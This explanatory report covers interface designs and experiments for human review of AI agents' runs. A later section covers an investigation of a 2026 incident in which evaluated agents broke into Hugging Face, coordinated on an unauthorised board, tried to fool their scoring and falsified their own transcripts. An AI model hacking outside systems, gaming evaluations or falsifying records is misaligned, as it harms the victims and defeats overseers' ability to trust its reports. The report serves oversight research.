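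*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using devil's advocates to challenge AI explanations, for example by describing conditions in which an explanation may be unreliable. The paper doesn't test this, and it mentions a difficulty from earlier research. Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that forced people to think harder led to better decisions when the AI was wrong, but people liked the most effective designs least. Reviewers may well switch off a critic that irritates them if they can.

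### When most flags are false

Whether a critic is worth having depends heavily on how many runs are faulty. Suppose that 5 of 100 runs are faulty and a critic flags 90% of faulty runs and 20% of sound ones. It will flag

0.90 × 5 = 4.5 faulty runs and 0.20 × 95 = 19 sound runs

so 19 of about 24 flags, or 81%, are false. If 50 of the 100 runs were faulty, the same critic would flag 45 faulty runs and 10 sound ones, and only 18% of its flags would be false. A critic that looks precise in an experiment can therefore be wrong most of the time in everyday use.

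A developer can make a critic quieter. McAleese and colleagues did this by changing how strongly the software favoured longer critiques, and longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more. With 5 faulty runs in 100, the choice might look like this:

| Critic | Faulty runs flagged (of 5) | Sound runs flagged (of 95) | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always argues that the run failed | 5 | 95 | 95% |
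| Flags 90% of faulty and 20% of sound runs | 4.5 | 19 | 81% |
| Flags 60% of faulty and 2% of sound runs | 3 | 1.9 | 39% |

The critic in the first row flags every run, so it can't help reviewers choose which ones to check. It could also do harm if reviewers believe it. If they responded to it as the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study responded to a single AI arguing for an assigned answer, they would catch about 4 of the 5 faulty runs and reject about 60 of the 95 sound ones. A critic must therefore be able to report that it found nothing serious. Saunders and colleagues' model wrote a critique even when a summary was perfect, but it also gave a separate score for whether the summary had any flaw, and people could use that score to decide whether to request a critique.

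A critic can be worth using even when a high share of its flags are false. If checking a run takes ten minutes, checking all 100 takes almost 17 hours. Checking only the 24 or so flagged by the middle critic takes about four hours and misses, on average, only 0.5 faulty runs.

This works only if people keep checking, and someone who finds that four flags in five are false may stop taking them seriously. If the reviewer dismisses half of the middle critic's flags without looking, they can catch at most 2.25 faulty runs on average. Checking all of the quiet critic's flags would be better, since those include 3 faulty runs. None of the experiments here followed reviewers long enough to show how quickly they stop checking.

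False charges can also hide inside correct rejections. Suppose the critic misses the guessed price but falsely claims that the two-year-old needs a ticket, and the parent rejects the total for that reason. Most studies would count this as a caught fault, yet the agent would "correct" the toddler's ticket and leave the guess in place. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, complain that research on AI-assisted checking has paid far too little attention to whether people find the true flaw. Their remedy is five collections of problems, in fields including medicine and mathematics, with solutions whose errors experts have marked. Tests of critics on agents' runs need the same kind of marking. (How accurately AI systems locate faults in agents' logs is a separate question from whether they help people do it.)

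### Planting false accounts

Airports already use planted faults to test baggage screeners. Software adds the image of a fictional weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. An interface for agents' work could similarly plant faults in its accounts. For example, it might attribute the child's price to the aquarium's ticket page, link to a page without that price, and record whether the parent accepts the total.

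The best argument for planting false accounts is that it gives reviewers feedback they rarely get otherwise. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned to resist a consistently wrong adviser only when they found out the right answers. Planting also makes faults less rare. For example, adding 5 false accounts to 100 runs that include 5 faulty ones doubles the number of problems a reviewer meets. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught silent defects more often straight after a visible failure, so a recently revealed plant might also keep people alert.

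The closest evidence on how well reviewers would catch planted false accounts comes from Saunders and colleagues' deliberately misleading summaries. Labellers missed most of the intended flaws, so an organisation that plants well-made false accounts should expect its reviewers to miss many of them. Critiques helped the labellers, which suggests using planted accounts to test reviewers both with and without the critic.

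A reviewer's score on accounts with planted faults can differ from their detection rate on real ones, because planted faults can be harder or easier to catch. In McAleese and colleagues' study, the inserted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than the natural bugs they were compared with. This was partly by design, since the contractors had to check that a critic sometimes missed each inserted bug, while somebody had already caught the natural ones.

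Training on planted faults can also teach the wrong habits. One version of CriticGPT, trained mostly on inserted bugs, learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs. People might do the same. If the planted fault is always a false price, reviewers will learn to check prices and may overlook a missing discount. Planted faults copied from earlier runs, including omissions, would be safer training material.

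The risk of planting a false account is that the reviewer may believe it and act on it. A parent might buy the passes before learning that the account was a test. A fluent explanation can make this more likely. Suh and colleagues cite an experiment in which 306 people judged loan applications, and plausible answers from an AI assistant led them to trust wrong predictions. The interface should therefore reveal a plant as soon as the reviewer accepts it, and replace it with the true account before allowing any purchase or other action. It should also keep the false account out of files that a colleague might read later.

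Reviewers who know about the tests may become suspicious of everything and reject more sound runs. A trial of planted accounts would have to count those rejections as well as the faults caught. Hiding the tests would avoid this for a while, but reviewers who discover that their software has deliberately shown them false accounts may stop believing the accurate ones.

Planting is more practical for an organisation than for one person. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted accounts, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Estimating it to within ten points either way takes about 92 planted accounts, or more than 1,800 reviews if one account in 20 is planted. The parent will never do that many, but a busy team might in a few weeks.

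## What must a reviewer be able to do besides read?

A parent who suspects the child's price still needs a way to act on the suspicion. Rejecting the whole account would discard the adult price and the cost of the passes, which may be right, and the family still wouldn't know what they would save. Contesting an account can involve up to six steps:

1. Ask a follow-up question, such as where the child's price came from.
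2. Dispute a named claim. Marking "the child's ticket costs $20" as wrong shows exactly which part of the account is in question.
3. Supply contrary evidence, say a page on the aquarium's website that lists the ticket at $15. HANSEL's replayed pages already let people look for such evidence without leaving the interface.
4. Have someone other than the explainer decide who is right.
5. Correct the account, including every later sentence that relied on the $20.
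6. Rerun the agent from the step where it guessed.

A chat window beside the account covers only the first step in contesting a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked. It distinguishes this from recourse, which usually means telling people what to change to get a better result next time.

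Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, list four requirements. The system must explain itself, the person must have grounds for objecting, the two must be able to interact, and the system must be able to correct whatever the person successfully disputes. Their example is a program that refuses loans to people with career breaks. An applicant could object to the refusal, or to the reasoning in her case, which counted parental leave as a gap in employment. A regulator could object to the rule as it applies to everyone.

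The parent could likewise dispute the total, the guessed price behind it, or the agent's habit of guessing. Without an explanation, they could dispute only the total, because they wouldn't know about the guess. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) points out that existing systems of this kind mostly handle objections to single outputs. With such a system, the parent would have to raise the same objection after every run.

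The fourth step gets less attention. In Leofante and colleagues' scheme, the challenged system also assesses the objection. An explainer could then defend a false claim, as the single advisers in consultancy did when they had to argue for a wrong answer, or give in to a mistaken parent. A program could settle a dispute over a ticket price by comparing the figure with the page. Vaguer disputes need a colleague or a separate AI that reads both the objection and the record.

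AgentGUI, the dashboard that draws agents as office workers, has a similar feature. An AI manager breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the agent's transcript and files, and sends the agent back if the work falls short. Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on a task that required compiling 15 files from a patient's chart, with 50 runs for each of four small models. One audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The scoring checked only that the files existed, so the test provides little evidence about disputes over whether a figure is right.

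### A small argument graph

Leofante and colleagues recommend computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a graph of claims that support or attack one another. When someone adds or changes a claim, a program recalculates the rest. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of a physician who adds that a patient shouldn't take a certain drug because of another condition. This claim attacks an argument for the drug, and the conclusion may change to avoiding the drug.

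One way to do the calculation is a scoring rule called DF-QuAD, which *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) uses. Each claim starts with a score τ between 0 and 1. Its supporters have a combined strength s, and its attackers a combined strength a. With a single supporter, s is that supporter's strength; with several, it is 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and the same goes for attackers. The claim's final strength is

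τ + (1 − τ)(s − a) if s ≥ a, and τ − τ(a − s) if a > s

For the aquarium, let the main claim be "the saving is right", with a starting score of 0.5. One claim supports it, "the child's price came from the aquarium's website", with a starting score of 0.8. The parent and the explainer then add claims in turn:

| Claim added | Its starting score | Strength of "the price came from the website" | Strength of "the saving is right" |
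|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Parent: the ticket page the agent opened shows no price for a five-year-old (attacks the price's source) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Explainer: the page shows the price once you pick a date (attacks the parent's claim) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Parent: the real price is $15 (attacks the saving directly) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The parent's first objection brings the score for the saving back to about 0.5, which is reasonable because a price without a source may still be correct. The explainer's reply restores some of the support, and the parent's evidence about the real price then lowers the score below 0.5.

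A user can predict the direction of each change by counting attacks. The explainer's reply attacks a claim that attacks a supporter of the saving. Because the number of attacks is even, the reply counts in the saving's favour. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* proves that raising the starting score of such a claim can't weaken the conclusion.

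The last row of the table also shows a weakness. If the ticket really costs $15, the saving is wrong, but it keeps a strength of 0.28 because the evidence about where the $20 came from partly cancels the refutation. The result also depends on starting scores that somebody must choose, and a user who can set them freely can win any argument. A spreadsheet would be better for a sum, because the parent could change $20 to $15 in one cell and the saving would fall by $20 without any scores. Graphs are more useful for disputes that don't reduce to arithmetic, such as whether the agent chose a suitable hotel. Leofante and colleagues wrote a position paper, so it offers no evidence that people catch more faults with a graph.

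### Rerunning from an edited message

Changing the agent's account of its work leaves the work itself as it was. If the agent never found the price, someone still has to find it, and the parent may want the agent to try again from the point where it went wrong.

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built AGDebugger for this purpose. It saves the state of every agent in a team before the team processes each message. For an agent that browses the web, the state includes the page's address and scroll position. When a user rewrites an earlier message and resumes from there, the tool restores the saved states and starts a new branch, with the old run still visible beside it. In the aquarium run, the parent could return to the message before the guess and add "find the price for a five-year-old and don't estimate it".

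The restored state is only approximate, because a web page may be running programs that the tool can't save. AGDebugger also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. If the agent had already bought the passes, a careless rerun might buy a second set.

The user study had two parts, both with people at Microsoft who had experience with language models. In the first, six people had 15 minutes to find the errors in each of two failed runs, one with AGDebugger and one with a version that couldn't reset or edit messages. They spent about ten minutes reading before they edited anything. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full one.

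In the second part, eight new people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the correct answer. Two succeeded. The eight made 24 edits: 14 added more specific instructions, and the others simplified an instruction or changed the plan. Participants rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average.

Several edits failed because participants didn't know how the agents worked. Some told the web-browsing agent to visit three sites before replying, but it could handle only one action per instruction. The parent knows even less about the agent's design than the participants did, so an interface for ordinary users should probably let them state what was wrong and use software to write the instruction.

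### What a rerun can and can't show

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so one successful rerun is weak evidence that an edit worked. Several of Epperson and colleagues' participants couldn't tell whether their edits had done anything. Magentic-UI guessed the youth price in half of its completed aquarium attempts, so a parent who adds "don't estimate" and gets a real price had about an even chance of getting one without the edit. Five successes in five reruns would be better evidence, since they would happen only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵) if the edit had no effect.

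Even an edit that works every time shows only what would change the result, not why the agent acted as it did. If adding "scroll to the bottom of the ticket page" always leads to the right price, the agent may have guessed because it thought the page ended higher up, or because it had seen the rest of the page and misread it. The new instruction could fix the run in either case. If the agent had two reasons for guessing and each was enough by itself, removing one would change nothing, even though it was a real reason.

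One of the two successful edits in the AGDebugger study told the agents to sort a table before reading it. The other told them to write code instead of searching the web, which produced the right answer without fixing whatever had gone wrong in the web search.

Counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the output, have a similar limitation. "With a $15 ticket, the saving would have been $20 lower" is true, but it doesn't reveal that the agent guessed. Leofante and colleagues criticise these explanations for leaving out the possibility that the decision was wrong and for revealing nothing about the steps behind it.

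Asking the agent for its reason doesn't reliably reveal the cause either. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* cites research by Chen and colleagues in which models' written reasoning omitted factors that had affected their answers. The parent may only need to know what fixes the total, but a developer who wants to prevent the next guess needs to know the cause.

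### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

All these tools depend on a reviewer who already has a doubt. Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to produce doubts by making people think before they accept anything. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or an enforced pause can prompt a doctor to reconsider a first impression.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the experiment that most later work cites. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the table combines them:

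| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. The forcing designs therefore seem to have kept people from using some correct advice.

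Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also gave them a lower rating for whether they would like to use the system frequently (3.62, compared with 3.78), but that difference could be chance. The paper is also the usual source for the claim that people dislike forcing designs, and its better evidence for this is that people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong.

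Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. On the table's first measure, those people improved by nearly the same amount as everyone else, from 8% to 29% compared with 9% to 26%. The gap was clearer on the harder task of also picking the best replacement, where people who enjoy effortful thinking rose from 2% to 11% and the rest from 3% to 6%.

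To decide first about an agent's run, a reviewer could read the record before the account, but that would take up the time the account was meant to save. A quicker way would be for the parent to write down a rough saving and the prices it depends on before reading the account. A surprising total, or a price missing from the account, would then stand out.

### Writing a reason for every decision

The most encouraging result for reviewers comes from a classroom study, *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students each wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. In the main comparison of 129 students, half accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the other half also had to write a brief reason for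 each decision.

Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who only clicked. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the suggestions had been an agent's runs, writing reasons would have raised the fault detection rate from 35% to 59% without increasing false rejections, a result few designs in this field have produced. If 20 of every 100 runs were faulty, overall accuracy would rise from about 72% to 81%, just above the 80% a reviewer would get by accepting everything.

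Requiring a separate click for each suggestion seems to have had very little effect. Of the students who only clicked, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, about the same as the 32% in a third group that could accept them all at once. Among students who wrote reasons, 16% accepted all eight. An interface that asks the parent to tick every line of an account may therefore add work without making the parent think much more carefully.

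Many of the students' reasons for accepting or rejecting suggestions were shallow. Some who accepted flawed suggestions wrote "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable", and some who rejected them gave the same short reason each time. Of the students who rejected the invented theory, only 14 questioned whether it was true, while 24 said it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it. Someone who rejects a fabrication for that reason might accept the next one if it fit their hypothesis.

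The experiment can't separate the effect of writing from that of the extra time, or of the hint that some suggestions deserve suspicion. Tao and colleagues argue that suspicion alone would also have lowered acceptance of the sound suggestions, but acceptance of those didn't fall. Half of the suggestions were flawed, a much larger share than students would normally see.

A parent who has to give a reason for accepting the child's price could easily write "seems right". Requiring a line from the record instead would make an empty answer harder to give, though nobody in this experiment had to provide one.

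Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested which questions to ask reviewers in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that showed them its planned steps and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse.

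Participants still thought the what-if question was more helpful. Answering it essentially means imagining a rerun, and AGDebugger's users also loved reruns, even though reruns didn't improve their descriptions of the errors.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Another way to make people think is to withhold the AI's verdict. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses a hypothesis and the system supplies evidence for and against it. The parent might choose "the agent guessed the child's price". The system would show the ticket page without a price, the remark about estimating, and any evidence against the hypothesis, then leave the conclusion to the parent. Unlike a debate, evaluative AI has no advocate for either side.

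Experiments on giving people evidence instead of a recommendation have had mixed results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments in which people given evidence decided more accurately and relied less on wrong advice than people given a recommendation with an explanation, though they also rejected correct advice slightly more often. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), decisions didn't improve, mental effort didn't change, and everyone who received evidence from the AI took longer. Many participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

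Superficial reading may explain the second result, since a list of evidence helps only people who weigh it. A more basic problem for reviewers is that the parent has to think of the hypothesis, so a design like this can help the parent test a doubt about the child's price but is unlikely to prompt one.

### Structured review of game-playing agents

A fixed procedure can prompt people to examine steps they would otherwise skip. The military has long used after-action reviews to work out what happened on a mission and why. Researchers adapted these reviews into AAR/AI, a seven-step process for judging AI agents that play strategy games. For each decision they examine, reviewers state what happened, why they think it happened and what should change.

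The faults in these studies were flaws in the agent's reasoning. AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) describes a neural network that acts as if damaged bases can sometimes be repaired, when the game doesn't allow it. At first, reviewers explored the agent however they liked, and their success varied widely. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who followed the AAR/AI process found a larger share of the agent's real flaws than people who didn't, and that a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. Both differences were significant. If the process had only made people more suspicious, they would probably have reported more false flaws.

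In earlier studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the process helped them organise their thoughts. When explanations were based on the agent's own model of the game, participants could also show that some of the model's predictions were false. A reviewer could check a web agent's record in the same way. If the agent wrote that it would find the youth price on the ticket page, the interface could show that prediction next to what the page displayed.

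A game gives reviewers clear rules to judge against, though, and a family outing doesn't.

### Will reviewers skip the slow steps?

One objection to all these designs is that people will avoid the effort when they can. Tao and colleagues required students to write reasons, but 16% still accepted everything. The median student in that group spent 123 seconds on eight decisions, or about 15 seconds each, including the writing. Outside a classroom, people can also switch the feature off or use a different product.

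One reply is to keep slow steps for decisions with high stakes, and a rough calculation shows where the line might be. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for eight decisions was 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 without, or about 22 extra seconds per decision. The reasons raised detection of flaws by 24 percentage points. If a share f of claims is faulty, a written reason is worth the time when missing a fault costs more than

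22 seconds ÷ (0.24 × f)

of the reviewer's time. That is about 8 minutes if one claim in five is faulty and about 31 minutes if one in twenty is. Most families would spend 8 minutes to avoid losing $20, but fewer would spend half an hour.

Software can recognise many actions that a rerun couldn't undo, such as payments and emails, even though it can't always tell what is at stake. The parent could read the account at leisure, and the interface would require a written reason for trusting the child's price only before the agent buys the passes. None of these experiments varied how often the demand appeared, so it is still unknown whether people would take a rare demand more seriously than a constant one.

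## How have AI-written accounts been used to investigate very large agent records?

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and left a record too long for anyone to read in full. Investigators later worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

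Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside team from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, all published accounts of what happened. Hugging Face and the outside team had AI systems do most of the reading.

### Starting from the victim's logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI analysis agents went through a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. The disclosure gives no error rate for the work and doesn't describe how staff checked it.

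Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of a later timeline that is more specific about the evidence. The summary covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. This clustering is more useful for searching than for reading, since each cluster contains fewer than three actions on average, and spending one minute on each would take over 100 hours. The actions came from logs on an outside computer that the agents had used. Hugging Face matched them to its own platform's logs, which gave it two records of some events, but it recovered only some of the agents' logs from the outside computer.

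Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The outside team also had trouble with safety filters until OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Anyone planning to use an AI explainer on records like these should test beforehand whether it will read them, because the parts it refuses will probably include the most harmful activity.

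### From 1,300 transcripts to a few snippets

The outside team gives the fullest description of the method. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had the transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board on which about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. Their analysis used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

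Much of it consisted of what they call classifier sweeps, each of which put one question to the whole set of transcripts:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in stretches short enough for it to take in at once, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as an agent trying to warn a human.
2. For each stretch, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
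3. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, looked up parts of the transcripts around them, and wrote up its conclusions with the most notable examples.
4. The researchers read what they could of these write-ups and checked some of the examples themselves.

They ran twelve sweeps over the full set. The analysis agents also matched messages on the board to the places in the transcripts where agents had written or read them. Without that context, the messages were hard to understand. For example, the researchers first thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

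The researchers read many of the messages themselves, along with chunks of transcripts. An analysis agent picked most of the chunks, OpenAI's staff suggested some, and others were chosen at random. On the first visit, the researchers also had the analysis agents build a transcript viewer with notes marking key events. Other researchers have tested this kind of overview with drill-down on single runs.

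But the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which was too much for the reviewers. The writing was often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve sweeps, Wijk and colleagues did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from the final visit.

Docent, from the research lab Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which works with the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, are ready-made tools for a similar process. The user writes a question, and a model answers it for every transcript, with references to the relevant messages. Someone with 500 aquarium runs could ask "Did the agent estimate a price?" and go straight to those messages. Clustering the answers might then show that most of the estimates concern the child's ticket. Before trusting the results, the user can label a few dozen runs by hand and compare those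 labels with the model's answers. This shows how many of the model's findings are false and also how many real cases it misses, which can't be learned from spot checks of the findings alone.

### How well did the AI systems find faults?

An early benchmark, *TRAIL* (2025), tested models on 148 agent logs in which people had marked the errors. The best model at the time scored 11% at finding and classifying them. Models have since improved too much for that figure to describe a current explainer. In the Hugging Face investigation, a 2026 model analyzed a real record, although nobody has a complete list of what it should have found.

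Some of its findings were false. The sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten cases, and the researchers counted only three to six of them as real. False alarms at that rate do little harm when there are only ten cases to check.

Missed cases are a bigger problem. Some agents had learned to make their own transcripts show a false result for a command, and the first sweep for deception missed this. The researchers found it during follow-up work on their last visit and ran a new sweep for it, which led to at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total. They then found several cases that the new sweep had also missed, including one involving a prominent agent, the one that had started the message board.

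Results also depended heavily on how the researchers defined the behaviour. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of deceiving the scoring system. An account that gives only one of these numbers should include the question used to produce it.

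The analysis agents made cruder mistakes as well. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took some time to notice such errors and expect that others remain. They believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but no person could have covered this much material in six days.

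The most worrying fault Wijk and colleagues found was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it in harmless terms. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

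GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, responsible for about 5% of the activity. The researchers noticed no case of it lying in its analysis, but say they might have missed one. Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to using it as the explainer, and some asked whether the team could have used a model from another company. Using another company's model would have been a sensible precaution, especially for second opinions such as the one on the malicious change.

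Another commenter pointed out that the problem gets worse with several layers of summary. If one AI summarises a run sympathetically and another summarises the summaries, the person reading the final version may see nothing that makes them doubt the first AI's description.

### How the team found out what was missing

The best part of the investigation was a check on how much of the record was missing. On their second visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. They took 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent look for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent traced only three of those to the agents that wrote them.

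OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the fifteen. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. On either count, most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI responded by supplying about 1,200 transcripts, which it chose with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The team already had some of them. This is a good example of how to contest an account, because the reviewers had specific evidence of a gap and the company that held the record filled most of it.

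The larger set changed the findings. For example, the researchers first learned from it that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. They could also now follow the large joint projects from start to finish.

Wijk and colleagues repeated the test with 100 new messages. The analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 and identified a likely author for six more. They conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. That is plausible, but a little stronger than the sample alone can support, since 99 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true share as low as 94.6%. The same sample suggests that the transcripts contain only slightly over 90% of the activity, because many have gaps or stop early.

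The test worked because the message board was a second record, which still held messages from agents whose transcripts were missing. The test couldn't reveal agents that had communicated only off the board. The researchers found some communication through other channels, but they think it was a small minority of all communication.

The falsified results are harder to deal with. All the ones the researchers found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" and apparently printed "SPOOFTEST". They looked for subtler cases and found none, but a good enough falsification would leave no trace. A tamper-evident log wouldn't have helped, since these entries were already false when they were recorded.

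Another check worth copying measured the error in the estimated times of agents' actions. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the analysis agents estimated the times from places where an agent had seen a clock. The researchers hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared each with its estimate. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the accuracy because known times tend to be close together, but few other claims in the investigation have a measured error rate.

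### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face's timeline describes the attacker as a single agent trying to steal the test's solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues describe about 700 agents, most of which were trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

Much of this difference probably comes from the records each team had. Hugging Face saw commands arriving from an outside computer that many agents shared, and it presented the motive as an inference. The outside team could read what agents wrote to themselves and to each other. Those messages are better evidence of a motive, but they are still the agents' own accounts, and AI systems sorted most of them. The outside team's evidence on the number of agents is much stronger than Hugging Face's.

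Even within one account, a count can depend on the method. Counting entries on the message board gave about 70,000 messages and files, while a second method that started from the transcripts gave about 110,000. Wijk and colleagues think the second number is too high, mainly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post.

The accounts also cover different periods. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside team to examine only 7 to 13 July. The team says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all of its transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded both the agents' use of unauthorised message boards, which began in May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

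The accounts draw on each other, so their agreement isn't always independent confirmation. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the timelines by Hugging Face and OpenAI, and OpenAI's report drew partly on the work of Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI (2026) also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done. But the METR and Redwood team didn't check some of OpenAI's claims. For instance, OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The team didn't see that report before publication, and judging the safeguards wasn't part of its task.

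METR had asked for more than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises its proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. In this case OpenAI set the dates, agreed on seven questions and could remove non-public information from the report. The team couldn't question the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their edits.

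The public can check even less, because OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning in the published report. The researchers paraphrased others, putting the paraphrases in curly brackets and using angle brackets where they weren't sure what the agent had meant. Any explainer could use similar marks, since without them a reviewer can't tell a confident reading from a guess.

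### What can a reviewer learn from sampling links?

Nobody can open every link in a thousand-page account, but a random sample can show roughly how many of its claims are wrong. If a reviewer checks n randomly chosen claims and all of them hold up, the true error rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3 ÷ n. Suppose that the account makes 5,000 linked claims and each takes three minutes to check:

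| Claims checked, all correct | Time | Error rate could still be | Wrong claims that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour | 13.9% | about 700 |
| 60 | 3 hours | 4.9% | about 240 |
| 300 | 15 hours | 1.0% | about 50 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the length of the account. A reviewer who checks sixty links learns almost as much about 100,000 claims as about 5,000, so sampling makes more sense the larger the investigation. But the reviewer or a simple program has to choose the links at random, because the examples an explainer selects reveal little about the rest of its work. An analysis agent had selected most of the passages that Wijk and colleagues read.

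These limits also assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong claim. If the reviewer catches only 70% of them, the error rate could still be as high as about 7% after 60 checks that find no errors. Even 70% is probably optimistic for these records, because an entry often makes no sense without the pages around it.

An account with a low error rate can still contain a false claim that would change the verdict. If there is one such claim among 5,000, a random sample of 60 has a 1.2% chance of including it. A reviewer should therefore check every claim on which the decision depends and sample only the rest.

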